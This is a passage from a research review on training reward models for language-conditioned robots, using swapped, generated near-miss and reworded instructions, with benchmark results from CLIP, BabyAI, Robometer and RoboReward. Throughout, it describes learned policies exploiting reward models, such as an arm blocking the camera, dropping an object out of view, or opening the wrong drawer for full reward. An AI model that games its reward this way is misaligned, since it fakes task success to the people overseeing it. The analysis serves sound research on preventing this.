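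These gains are small, and they came from attributes such as colour and size, where strict accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.7%. For relations, it fell from 52.6% to 51.9%. The language model had mostly replaced nouns and seldom relations, but generating more rewordings of relations made no significant difference. The lack of improvement on relations is a serious limit because most robot instructions depend on them.

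The balance between the two kinds of example also matters. A model trained on hard positives alone seemed to learn that edits never change the meaning, and it scored only 58.5% accuracy on the usual synonym test. Training on one kind of rewording did little to reduce errors on the other, so a reward model would need examples of every kind of rewording its users might write.

Kamath and colleagues also argue that looser paraphrases, which restructure the whole sentence, make models more oversensitive, but their figures are mixed. When an earlier method added such paraphrases, strict accuracy on reordering fell from 61.6% to 45.4%. On synonyms, however, the share of cases where the false caption ranked between the two true ones fell from 39.9% to 29.8%.

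Fine-tuning also made CLIP worse at recognising objects, as tested on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 53.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, to 50.4% with hard negatives, and to 49.9% with both hard negatives and hard positives. Most of the loss therefore came from COCO's narrow set of photographs. A reward model fine-tuned on one kitchen could similarly get worse at recognising objects elsewhere.

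Two papers from 2025 also use several true captions per image. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) joins two images into one and pairs it with four true captions and one false caption, made by swapping a word between the two original captions. The false caption contains no new words, and different wording alone no longer indicates that a caption is false.

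*Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) trains the text encoder partly by reconstructing a different caption of the same image, which reduced its dependence on exact wording. The method also uses paraphrases from a language model. Replacing 10% of these with unrelated captions lowered the average score on tests of word order and relations only from 64.1 to 62.9, and replacing 20% lowered it to 62.1. Unrelated captions are a milder error than near misses labelled as paraphrases, which would teach a reward model to accept the mistakes it should catch.

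### Adding one false detail

Most of these tests swap or replace something in a caption. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, instead add a false detail to a short, true caption. If an image shows a dog but no skateboard, "a dog" should score higher than "a dog on a skateboard". CLIP scored the true caption higher only 34.0% of the time, and 27.8% when the false detail was a relation. NegCLIP did so 53.8% of the time overall and 45.5% for relations, which is still worse than guessing.

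A similar mistake could lead a reward model to score a half-finished task highly. If the instruction is to put the ball by the key and close the drawer, the model might give a high score once the ball is by the key, even if the drawer is still open.

Using a language model to write more negatives didn't solve this. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) generated 2.07 million false captions, five for each original, using prompts designed to avoid captions that were still true. Its model scored 46.2% on the test by Kargi and colleagues, below NegCLIP, which makes its negatives with simple word swaps.

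Their own model, CS-CLIP, did much better by training on parts of captions. A language model extracts phrases such as "brown horse" and "horse near barn", then makes a minimal false edit to each, such as "white horse" or "horse inside barn". CS-CLIP learns to score each true phrase above its edited version, alongside the usual training on whole captions. It scored the short, true caption above the one with a false detail 76.4% of the time, and 79.2% when that detail was a relation.

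In 58.2% of cases, CS-CLIP ranked a longer true caption above the short one and the short one above the half-truth, more often than the comparison models did. It had therefore not simply learned to prefer short captions.

But some of CS-CLIP's accuracy may be specific to one generator's edits. When a different language model wrote the false details, its accuracy on relations fell from 79.2% to 63.4%. CLIP's also fell, from 27.8% to 21.3%, so the new set was probably harder, but CS-CLIP lost more than twice as many percentage points. Tests of a hardened reward model should therefore include descriptions from a generator it did not train against.

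### One caption and two scenes

Nearly all these tests compare several captions with one image, whereas a policy's reward compares many behaviours with one goal description.

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, test both directions with their benchmark, BiSCoR-Ctrl. Each example has two computer-generated scenes that differ in one respect, such as which of two objects is red, and one true caption for each scene. To succeed, a model must choose the right caption for each scene and the right scene for each caption. A model that scored at random would succeed one time in six, because the two correct scene-caption pairs must have the two highest of the four scores.

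CLIP succeeded 1.4% of the time and four newer models between 3.8% and 8.5%, all worse than random scores would. One likely reason is that the scenes look so alike that a model picks the same caption for both, which always fails. The scenes also look nothing like the photographs these models learned from, so the result reflects two difficulties, both of which a reward model for a simulated robot would often face. Extra training meant to teach such distinctions raised scores on benchmarks that resembled the training data, but did not consistently help on unfamiliar scenes like these.

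Miranda and colleagues blame the comparison between image and text more than the encoders. CLIP represents the whole image and the whole caption as one vector each and compares them with a single cosine, which can lose information about which colour belongs to which object. Without retraining CLIP, they cut each image into overlapping pieces, split the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", matched each phrase with its most similar piece and averaged the similarities. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 24.9%. It reached 76.5% on swapped colours but stayed below 5% on swapped sizes and on counting. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) also locates the problem in the comparison between images and text, but still uses swapped captions to improve it.

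If they are right, hard negatives may be the wrong remedy for at least some errors. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) goes further by training on short phrases for single objects and their attributes, with no false captions. It argues that gains from hard negatives often disappear on slightly different tasks. However, it covers only attributes and leaves other distinctions to future work. CS-CLIP is evidence to the contrary, because it kept the single cosine and still improved greatly on false relations.

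Matching phrases with pieces of an image would also give a policy a new way to exploit the reward. For "the green ball next to the red key", the phrases "green ball" and "red key" can each match a piece of the image well, wherever the objects are in the scene. Only the similarity to the full caption could reflect whether the two objects are together, and it would be one of three similarities in the average. A policy could raise the other two by showing both objects clearly to the camera, without moving either one.

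## Agents rewarded by models trained on swapped instructions

Unlike caption tests, experiments that train a policy against the reward show whether the policy can still find behaviour that the reward model overrates. The experiments closest to the proposal keep a recorded episode but replace its instruction with another chosen at random. In a simulated grid world, this helped agents go from mostly failing to succeeding nearly every time, but agents seem to have exploited one version of the reward.

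### Learning a reward from the agent's own attempts

These experiments were attempts to improve generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Its discriminator, which serves as the reward model, estimates the probability D that an episode came from the expert's recorded demonstrations. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), so an episode with D = 0.5 earns 0.69 and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.30.

The agent's own attempts serve as the negatives, so once it begins to succeed, some of them are false negatives.

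*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* adapted the idea to written instructions in a method called AGILE. Its agent follows 990 instructions for moving coloured blocks around a five-by-five grid, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model takes a single picture of the grid and an instruction as input. Its positive training examples are pictures of finished tasks with their instructions, and its negatives are pictures of grids the agent reached, paired with the instruction it was following. At each step, the agent earns a reward if the model assigns a probability above one half to the task being finished.

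To limit false negatives, AGILE ranks the negatives by their current score and discards the highest-scoring ones. Discarding 75% of the negatives worked best. Such a high rate is reasonable because episodes last 30 steps, and an agent that finishes in 8 steps and then leaves the blocks alone spends 73% of its time in grids that satisfy the instruction.

With this setting, agents succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. The best agents trained on the true reward reached 99.9%, with the help of an extra training task. When AGILE discarded fewer negatives, agents learned faster at first, but their performance started to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding too many negatives made the reward model accept more unfinished grids.

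Even with good settings, the reward model accepted many unfinished grids early in training. The paper suggests that these mistakes may have helped by giving the agent an easier target at first, which became stricter as the reward model improved. Huang and colleagues found false rewards harmful, but their reward model did not learn from the agent's attempts, so it could not correct its mistakes.

AGILE's filter cannot distinguish real successes from failures that the reward model scores highly. If the agent finds an unfinished grid that the model scores at 0.95, the filter will probably discard it as a suspected success, and the model will not learn from the mistake. The proposed loop is meant to find these hard negatives. They did little damage here, perhaps because the grid is so small and the best results used more than 100,000 examples of finished tasks.

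The same paper tested whether the trained reward model could be used to train an agent further. After the agent's initial training, all red squares were made immovable, which reduced its success on instructions involving them from 98% to 52%. Further training with rewards from the frozen model raised this to 69.3%. A hardened reward model would need to be reusable in this way, although the agent in this test already knew most of the task.

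In a harder task, the agent had to build shapes such as a circle or a snake from four blocks. Human judges found that it built the right shape in 58% of 200 episodes. It succeeded 92% of the time when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, and 24% of the time when four blocks of another colour were in the way. This agent had the highest learned reward of ten runs. Most of its failures came from blocks getting in the way, although selecting by learned reward could have favoured a run that exploited that reward.

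### Treating attempts as unlabelled

Instead of guessing which attempts are successes, Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat all the agent's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of the attempts are successes, and successful attempts resemble the demonstrations, then

(1 − η) · (loss on failures) = (loss on all attempts) − η · (loss on demonstrations)

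Each loss here is the average penalty for labelling those episodes as failures. The right-hand side depends only on the demonstrations, the attempts and a value for η. Chuang and colleagues used the same subtraction to correct for false negatives.

Suppose half the attempts are successes, and the reward model scores successes at 0.9 and failures at 0.1. Labelling a success as a failure gives a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.30, and labelling a failure correctly gives a loss of −log 0.9 = 0.11. The average loss over all attempts is 1.20. GAIL would train the model to reduce this average, mostly by lowering the scores of successes. Subtracting half of 2.30 leaves 0.05, which is the contribution of the failures alone, so lowering the scores of successes no longer reduces the loss.

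The estimate can become negative when a large network memorises the demonstrations. Xu and Denil therefore use an existing method to set a lower bound on it.

They compared their version with GAIL on simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. When a robot arm had to lift a toy banana, their agents did almost as well as the expert and learned faster than agents trained with GAIL. When it had to stack one cube on another, their agents did much better than GAIL's but not as well as the expert.

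On the lifting task, the reward models were also tested on demonstrations held back from training. GAIL's model kept recognising its training demonstrations but increasingly rejected the new ones, because it had learned to identify particular recordings instead of success. The version with unlabelled attempts continued to accept both.

The true value of η rises as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. On the lifting task, the model classified everything as a failure when η was low and as a success when it was high, and 0.5 worked best. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) later also used 0.5 throughout. A rough constant can evidently be good enough, though Xu and Denil expect the best value to vary with the task and the number of demonstrations.

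They also used the method to guard an ordinary reward model, trained on episodes with known rewards. A second model learned which situations resembled that training data, and the agent received no reward in any other situation. The examples of exploitation without this guard are vivid:

- A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving.
- The arm dropped the banana while its gripper was outside the camera's view, and the reward stayed high.
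- The arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects instead of stacking the cubes.

The guard reduced the reward in all three cases. On the lifting task, the guarded agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. None of these tricks involves misreading an instruction, and contrasting descriptions might not have prevented any of them.

### Successes labelled as failures in BabyAI

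Żołna and colleagues measured how much false negatives harm GAIL on three tasks from the BabyAI grid world. In GoToLocal the agent walks to a named object, in PickupLoc it picks up an object described partly by its position, and in PutNextLocal it puts one object next to another.

They used oracle filtering to diagnose the problem. It removes successful attempts from the negatives using the simulator's true reward. The agent never sees the true reward, so any improvement must come from training the reward model on better negatives. Oracle filtering corresponds to a perfect validity check in the proposed loop.

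Oracle filtering needs the reward function that imitation learning is supposed to replace, so Żołna and colleagues also developed a practical alternative called Fake Conditioning, which randomly swaps instructions. If the agent has walked to the yellow key as instructed, the episode becomes a negative example for "go to the red ball", and that label is almost certainly right.

The agent's reward is the average of the rewards from two models, one trained on swapped instructions and the other a completion detector. The completion detector learns to tell finished demonstrations from the same demonstrations cut short, with the correct instruction in both cases. A demonstration that stops early has not completed the task, so its negative label is always correct.

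The table shows success rates with the smallest demonstration sets, which had about 2,000 episodes for GoToLocal, 5,500 for PickupLoc and 3,900 for PutNextLocal. Behavioural cloning, the simplest alternative, trains the agent to copy the expert's actions without a reward.

| Method | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| behavioural cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
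| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| swaps on the agent's episodes | 90.3% | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| the same with completion detector | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Removing false negatives nearly doubled GAIL's success rate on GoToLocal. Most of the practical method's gain came from the swapped instructions, and the completion detector added another 7 to 9 percentage points.

With 64 times as many demonstrations, GAIL reached 98.7%, 98.2% and 94.9%, so false negatives were most harmful when demonstrations were scarce. This fits what Xu and Denil saw on the lifting task, since a model can memorise a small set of recordings more easily than a large one.

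On PutNextLocal, random swaps did much better than a perfect filter. This may be because the filter leaves only the agent's failures as negatives, and a reward model can often recognise those by their clumsiness without using the instruction. With swaps, a competent episode can also be a negative, so the model has to compare the behaviour with the instruction. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

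Swapping instructions also helped on a task with only one instruction, "go to the red ball", which leaves nothing to swap. Żołna and colleagues trained an agent on the broader GoToLocal task and then tested it on the red-ball task. With the smallest set of demonstrations, the agent succeeded 98.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for GAIL trained only on red-ball demonstrations.

### Swaps on expert episodes

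The swaps above used the agent's episodes, so the reward model kept training on new behaviour. Another version swaps instructions only on the expert's demonstrations, so the reward model's training data never depend on the agent. This is closer to hardening a reward model on recorded data before any policy trains against it.

| Reward for PutNextLocal | 1/64 of the demonstrations | 1/8 | all |
|---|---|---|---|
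| GAIL | 26.9% | 80.8% | 94.9% |
| swaps on the agent's episodes | 91.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| swaps on expert episodes | 91.0% | 97.9% | 53.1% |
| the same with completion detector | 96.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

With all 250,000 demonstrations, the agent whose reward model was trained on swapped instructions for expert episodes had a success rate of 53.1%, compared with 94.9% for GAIL. Żołna and colleagues attribute this to the agent exploiting the reward model, which had never been trained on the agent's behaviour. Every recording showed an expert completing some task, so the model had no examples of an agent acting without completing any task.

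The reward model trained on swapped instructions couldn't train a reliable agent, even though it had plenty of descriptions that were almost certainly false of their episodes. Of all the results, this one gives the most reason to doubt that false descriptions alone can harden a reward model.

The low success rate may not be due to exploitation, though. The same method reached 97.9% with an eighth of the data, and there is no obvious reason why more demonstrations would make exploitation easier. Each result is an average of three runs, so two runs at 80% and one complete failure would give the same figure. The paper says results hardly varied between runs on solved tasks, but this task was not solved. It also doesn't describe what the agents did to earn their reward, so exploitation remains an inference from the low success rate.

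The PickupLoc results give some support to that inference. With all the demonstrations, agents reached 94.6% when the reward model was trained on swaps from expert episodes and 99.5% when it was trained on swaps from the agent's episodes. On GoToLocal, the simplest of the three tasks, the two kinds of swap gave almost the same result.

The completion detector raised the PutNextLocal result from 53.1% to 99.6%, possibly by lowering the reward for unfinished tasks. Suppose the agent carries the green ball halfway to the red key and stops, and the model trained on swaps scores this 0.9, the same as a true success. Both episodes then earn 2.30. If the completion detector scores the unfinished episode 0.1 and the finished one 0.9, the average of the two rewards falls to 1.20 for stopping halfway and stays at 2.30 for finishing.

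The detector's negative examples keep the instruction and change the behaviour, so they are not contrasting descriptions. They also all come from expert recordings. Preventing this kind of exploitation may therefore not require an agent's own failures, as long as the reward model trains on some behaviour that falls short of the goal.

Żołna and colleagues also tried adding a GAIL-style model that did not receive the instruction and rewarded the agent for resembling the expert in general. The aim was to keep the agent close to behaviour that the main model could evaluate. This raised the result with all the demonstrations from 53.1% to 78.5%, but lowered the result with the fewest from 91.0% to 37.6%. A likely reason for the drop is that the extra model again treated the agent's successes as negatives.

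### Mismatches visible in the first frame

Some swapped instructions name objects that aren't in the room, which makes the mismatch clear from the first frame. This could be true of most swaps. As an invented example, suppose instructions can name any of 18 objects, each room contains five of them, and the task is to put one object next to another. There are 18 × 17 = 306 possible instructions, or 305 without the original. Only 19 of these name two objects that are both in the room.

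A reward model could therefore reject 94% of random swaps just by checking whether the named objects are present. If half its training pairs are true matches, this rule classifies 97% of all pairs correctly. But a policy normally receives instructions it can carry out, and for those the rule gives full reward whatever the policy does.

The reversed instruction is one of the 305 alternatives, so a random swap produces it about 0.3% of the time, or around 800 times in 250,000 episodes with one swap each. The agents' success rate exceeded 99%, so they evidently learned the difference between moving the ball and moving the key. They may not have learned it from the swaps, because the true demonstrations also show which object to move, and the completion detector compares finished and unfinished versions of that task.

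The shortcut does not help the completion detector, because a full demonstration and its shortened version start with the same frame and have the same instruction. Żołna and colleagues did not try choosing swapped instructions that name objects in the room, which would also remove the shortcut and would make near misses such as the reversal 16 times as common in the example.

Swapping instructions on the agent's episodes allows a different shortcut. All the true matches then come from the expert and all the mismatches from the agent, so a reward model could lower its loss by recognising the agent's style. Swapping instructions on expert episodes avoids this, because the same recordings appear with both true and false instructions. Udandarao and colleagues similarly recommended taking true and false captions from the same source.

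These shortcuts did not stop the best BabyAI agents from learning, but the setting was simple. The instructions follow a few templates, and the agent sees a small patch of grid with clearly distinct objects. The results also depended on letting agents end an episode themselves with a "done" action, which is unrelated to the negatives. Without it, the success rate on PutNextLocal fell from 99.6% to 15.9%.

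### Random swaps on robots

Several later projects have used randomly swapped instructions to train reward models for robots, where the images and language are much messier than in BabyAI. They do not repeat the BabyAI comparison, because they usually combine the swaps with other methods and their robot experiments don't include a version without the swaps.

In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) recorded instructions for 3,000 episodes of a robot arm at a desk. Their reward model compares the first and last images of an episode with an instruction. Some negative training examples pair the images with another episode's instruction. Others keep the correct instruction but reverse the order of the images, so that opening a drawer looks like closing it.

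Their robot used a learned model of the scene to predict the results of many possible movements, then chose the movements with the highest predicted reward, rather than training a policy on the reward. Like policy training, this method searches for behaviour that the reward model rates highly, so it can expose similar errors.

| Instruction | Swaps and reversed images | Swaps only |
|---|---|---|
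| open the left drawer | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| open the right drawer | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| move the stapler | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| reach the marker | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| reach the cabinet | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With swapped instructions alone, the robot could reach the right object but mostly failed to do anything with it. Nair and colleagues suggest that the reversed images stop the reward model from relying only on which objects are in view. As in BabyAI, random swaps worked much better once the reward model also trained on altered behaviour. Each task had only ten trials, but the drawer and stapler results all agree.

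In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. The training target rises steadily from 0 to 1 when a video is paired with its own instruction, and stays at 0 when the video is unrelated to the instruction. They also made artificial failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so a robot that has just grasped a cup appears to let it go.

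In simulation, agents trained with this reward succeeded at eight new tasks about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for the best competing reward. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. The agents also received a bonus whenever they truly succeeded, so they depended less on the learned reward than the BabyAI agents did.

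Zhang and colleagues tested which components helped by measuring how well the reward model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. The correlation with the correct order was 0.82. It fell to 0.56 without the rewound videos, and to 0.62 without the alternative wordings of instructions, which are hard positives. They did not test the model without the mismatched videos, so the contribution of the swaps is unknown.

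The largest test of random swaps is *Robometer*, a reward model that later led robots to open the wrong drawer. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot and from people. In one of its three kinds of comparison, the model is given two episodes with different instructions, along with one of those instructions. It learns to prefer the episode that matches and to score the other as having made no progress. The other two kinds use failed attempts and rewound videos.

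In Liang and colleagues' own robot experiments, training on Robometer's reward raised success on one task from 20% to 85%. Training on the reward from *RoboReward*, a model that uses generated near-miss instructions, reached only 55% because RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot handled the wrong object. Liang and colleagues also paired videos of unfamiliar tasks with one another's instructions, and Robometer separated the correct pairs from the rest more clearly than the other models did. But these mismatches were between different tasks, much like those in Robometer's training.

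Luo and colleagues used finer distinctions in the test that revealed Robometer's confusion about drawers. They rescored 3,584 drawer episodes with different instructions, and the table shows Robometer's average estimated probability of success.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the top drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| open the middle drawer | .679 | .619 |
| open the top drawer | .747 | .602 |
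| open the bottom drawer | .761 | .641 |
| pick up the cup | .012 | .017 |

Robometer almost completely rejected the instruction about the cup, but episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer scored highest when the instruction named the bottom one.

One would expect this result from random swaps. In a collection of a million varied episodes, a random instruction is much more likely to involve a different action than the same action on a neighbouring drawer, so the reward model can reject nearly all such swaps by recognising the action. This explanation is still untested, because nobody has trained two versions of Robometer that differ only in how close the swapped instructions are to the originals.

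The confusion also affects when training episodes end. Liang and colleagues end an episode once Robometer's estimate of success exceeds 0.6. In some of Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, that rule would have accepted 73% of the true successes and 89% of the episodes in which the robot opened the wrong drawer.

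## Robot reward models trained on generated near-miss instructions

Randomly swapping instructions between videos rarely pairs a video of one drawer with an instruction about the drawer beside it. A language model can write such near misses, and *RoboReward* used this method to build a training set of about 45,000 scored examples. Robots learned two real tasks from the resulting reward model, but in tests with a distractor object, they also learned to handle the distractor.

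### Turning successful videos into failures

Most large collections of robot videos contain few failures, because people recorded them to show robots what to do. *RoboReward* starts from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million successful demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. It keeps the video and changes the instruction, a technique known as counterfactual relabelling:

1. GPT-5 mini, a model from OpenAI that can read images, looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
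2. Using this description, GPT-5 mini plans instructions that the video would satisfy to different degrees.
3. Qwen3, a small language model, writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4. The original instruction has a score of 5.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and their scores. If they are inconsistent, it rejects them and the process starts again.

The table gives invented instructions for a video in which a robot arm moves a green ball next to a red key.

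| Score | Meaning | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | meets every requirement | put the green ball next to the red key |
| 4 | misses one minor requirement | put the green ball next to the red key with its logo facing up |
| 3 | good progress, but misses a major requirement | put the green ball on top of the red key |
| 2 | a small step towards the goal | put the green ball in the cup at the far end of the table |
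| 1 | no relevant change | close the drawer |

The prompts are meant to prevent false negatives. A new instruction must not be an easier part of the original task or describe something that was already true at the start. It is unclear how to classify the reversed instruction, "put the red key next to the green ball". Under the planning prompt, GPT-5 mini must judge only the final state, and the ball and key end up side by side whichever of them moved.

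The pipeline also cuts successful videos short and keeps their original instructions to produce examples of partial progress. GPT-5 mini checks the scores for these examples too. Natural failures come from RoboArena, a set of robot trials in which human evaluators scored how far each robot got. RoboArena supplies 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples.

The research team then fine-tuned the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to take a video and an instruction and output a score from 1 to 5. Both versions learn a target score for each video and instruction, such as 3, without a contrastive loss that compares the instruction with others. This makes the offset that InfoNCE leaves free less of a concern, because a score that is too high counts as an error regardless of how other instructions would score.

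The generator also writes all its instructions before training begins, so it can't target the ones RoboReward gets wrong. Of the steps in the proposed loop, the pipeline generates descriptions, checks them and trains on them, but it doesn't select the hardest ones or run the generator again on the trained model. If RoboReward still confused two drawers after training, the pipeline wouldn't produce more examples about drawers.

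### What each kind of example added

The team tested the reward models on 2,831 examples kept out of training and measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one. They also trained the smaller model on reduced versions of the data.

| Training data for the smaller model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
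| no clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| no clipped videos or generated instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| none (Qwen3-VL before fine-tuning) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Adding the generated instructions lowered the overall error by 0.375, and adding the clipped videos lowered it by another 0.230. But the model trained without either did much worse than the original Qwen3-VL, which had no fine-tuning. Every Open X-Embodiment video in the fine-tuned model's training data had a score of 5, which encouraged it to give high scores to anything that resembled those videos. Some of the 0.375 therefore comes from correcting the effect of this one-sided data. The model trained with the generated instructions beat the original Qwen3-VL on the whole benchmark only when the clipped videos were added too.

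The benchmark also favours models trained on this kind of data. Its overall error weights 23 datasets equally, so RoboArena counts for one twenty-third of it despite supplying 1,000 of the 2,831 examples. The other 22 datasets contain negatives from the same pipeline that produced the training data. A human annotator confirmed every label, which removes many mistakes, but correctly labelled failures may still differ from the ones a learning robot would produce.

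On RoboArena, where the failures are natural, the three fine-tuned models were almost equally accurate, and the one trained without generated negatives was slightly ahead. Generated negatives may still help with natural failures, because all three models had trained on thousands of RoboArena examples, which may have already taught them what they needed for that robot. A better test would use natural failures from a kind of robot that had contributed only successes to the training data.

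No run removed the generated instructions while keeping the clipped videos, so the instructions' contribution to the full model is unknown. It could be small, because a clipped video already shows the model a failure. In the earlier experiments on BabyAI and on a robot at a desk, changing the behaviour in addition to using random swaps helped a great deal.

Clipping may also have helped by making an instruction's wording a less reliable clue to its score. Without clipped videos, every original instruction from Open X-Embodiment has a score of 5 and every generated one has a lower score, so a model could learn to tell the two apart from the wording alone. Clipped videos pair original instructions with low scores too. But generated instructions still never score 5, and the paper does not report a test in which the model sees only the text.

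The benchmark may also favor GPT-5 mini, which planned and checked the generated examples. The human annotators saw its reasoning when they reviewed them. GPT-5 mini came second of 22 models, with an error of 0.691, behind the larger RoboReward. On RoboArena, where people assigned the scores, it did slightly worse than the larger Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning (an error of 0.862 against 0.847). On the other datasets it did far better (0.683 against 0.894). GPT-5 mini may simply be good at judging those videos, but we would expect the same pattern if the benchmark partly measured agreement with GPT-5 mini.

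Fine-tuning the larger Qwen3-VL on the full data reduced its error by 0.234 on those datasets and by 0.079 on RoboArena. The RoboArena figure is probably the better estimate of how much RoboReward reduces error on natural failures.

### Two tasks on a real robot

The team also used the larger RoboReward model to train a real robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. The table shows success rates over 20 trials per task.

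| Reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| human judgement | 75% | 90% |

With scores from Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google robotics model, as the reward, the robot hardly improved at moving the monkey. With RoboReward's scores, it came much closer to its performance with human feedback. RoboReward had not trained on either setting, so the experiment shows that its scores can be useful in new ones.

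The paper doesn't measure exploitation. It reports how often the robot succeeded, but not what the robot did when it failed or how highly RoboReward scored those failures. After training on RoboReward, the robot failed to open the drawer in 4 of 20 trials. Those failures could have been feeble attempts that scored low or a trick that earned a perfect score. Measuring exploitation would have required tracking both the learned reward and the true success rate through training, and sorting the failures by type.

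The experiment also gave the robot limited opportunity to find a trick. Training lasted 6,000 steps, or about 86 full-length attempts. The learning algorithm left the robot's existing policy unchanged and only chose the random inputs that the policy started from. The scenes seem to have contained only one drawer and one toy, so the robot had no similar object to confuse with the right one.

These runs also don't show what the near-miss instructions contributed, because they compared RoboReward with Gemini Robotics-ER, which differs in much more than its negative examples. A fairer comparison would train one robot with rewards from RoboReward and another with rewards from the same model trained without the generated instructions.

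*RoboReward* provides separate evidence that accuracy on recorded episodes matters. In three simulated tasks, the team trained robots on reward models saved at different stages of training, and the more accurate models produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports using accuracy on recorded episodes to choose between early and late versions of one model. But most kinds of error probably shrink together as training continues, so the correlation is weak evidence about a model that has low average error but keeps making one particular mistake.

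### Why RoboReward may still reward the wrong object

Luo and colleagues tested for one such mistake by training a simulated robot with the larger RoboReward model, on the same middle-drawer task they had used for Robometer. Success rose by 5.9 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 11.6 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal had raised success without clearly raising these failures.

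On a scale from 0 to 1, RoboReward gave the starting policy's successes and its wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95. The average for all attempts was 0.79, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.72. From the averages for successes, wrong-drawer failures and all attempts, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted before training that wrong-drawer failures would increase. The prediction needed 512 attempts by the starting policy, about a tenth of the 5,040 used in one training run, so the same comparison would be a practical first test for any hardened reward model.

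RoboReward was trained on real videos, so the simulator's images may have made its scores less reliable. The images can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues saw it give top scores for handling the wrong object in their robot experiments too.

A model trained on near-miss instructions ought to be good at this distinction, and the prompts in *RoboReward* suggest why it might not be. Suppose a video shows a robot opening the middle drawer, and the generator considers the instruction "open the top drawer". Three rules stand in the way:

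- For scores of 3 and 4, the instruction must keep the original target object. The prompt specifically forbids switching from "cabinet" to "upper cabinet door".
- For a score of 1, the prompt's example is a robot that handled a completely different object, which encourages easy mismatches.
- The validity check must reject an instruction if its main object doesn't match the one in the video. The same prompt gives handling the wrong object as an example of a score of 1, so the check has conflicting orders.

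These rules are sensible because models often misname objects, and a misnamed object makes the score meaningless. But they probably discard many of the near misses that would teach RoboReward to tell the drawers apart. Nobody has reported how many wrong-object instructions survived, or trained a version with more of them, so this explanation is a guess. If it's right, the remedy would be to check each instruction against a record of which object the robot touched, which a simulator can provide, instead of rejecting every instruction that names a different object.

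Luo and colleagues also tried training on labelled behaviour. They fitted a small classifier to 384 drawer attempts, most of them from earlier rounds of policy training, with labels from the simulator. Given a random success and a random wrong-drawer failure, the classifier scored the success higher 86% of the time, compared with 37% for Robometer. They then multiplied the two scores to make a combined reward. From a starting success rate of 23.0%, robots reached 38.5% with the combined reward and 31.4% with Robometer alone. The combined reward caused no clear increase in wrong-drawer failures.

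The classifier works for only one task and doesn't take the instruction as input, so it can't replace a general reward model. Still, a few hundred correctly labeled attempts were enough to teach it a distinction that Robometer had missed after training on more than a million episodes.

### True instructions with new wording

No generated instruction in *RoboReward* has a score of 5. The pipeline corrects the spelling and grammar of the original instructions, but it adds no hard positives, and its check tends to flag synonyms. Caption models trained only on false edits also learned to give true rewordings lower scores. RoboReward could have learned to do the same, which would make its rewards less reliable when a user phrases a task unusually.

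*ProgressCompass* (2026) tests a related problem in models that estimate how much of a task a robot has completed, on a scale up to 100. One test removes steps from the instruction, so the robot has done more than the instruction requires and the correct final estimate is 100. Only the paper's own model reached 100. Its estimates were off by 15.8 points on average, compared with 24.0 to 40.2 for the other models.

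Another test replaces the instruction with one from an unrelated field, so the correct estimate is always zero. The model VLAC got a perfect result, but its estimate also ended at −63.8 when the instruction was correct. A reward model can pass a test made only of false instructions by rejecting everything, so even a larger test would need to include true ones. The test set had only 15 examples across its three parts, so the rankings are uncertain.

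*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from 35 tasks with two-armed robots. One of its tests leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged and gives the reward model a different goal. The paper reports that models trained to grade partial outcomes and individual steps were good at noticing such changes. This supports the general approach of RoboReward, whose five-point scale grades partial outcomes.

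But the models in that comparison differ in size, data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of near-miss instructions. Liu and colleagues also found that even models that followed the goal closely struggled to recognise when a robot had corrected a mistake. A learning robot constantly makes and corrects mistakes, but rewriting the instruction for a flawless demonstration gives a reward model no examples of mistakes or corrections.

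### Finding near misses in the dataset

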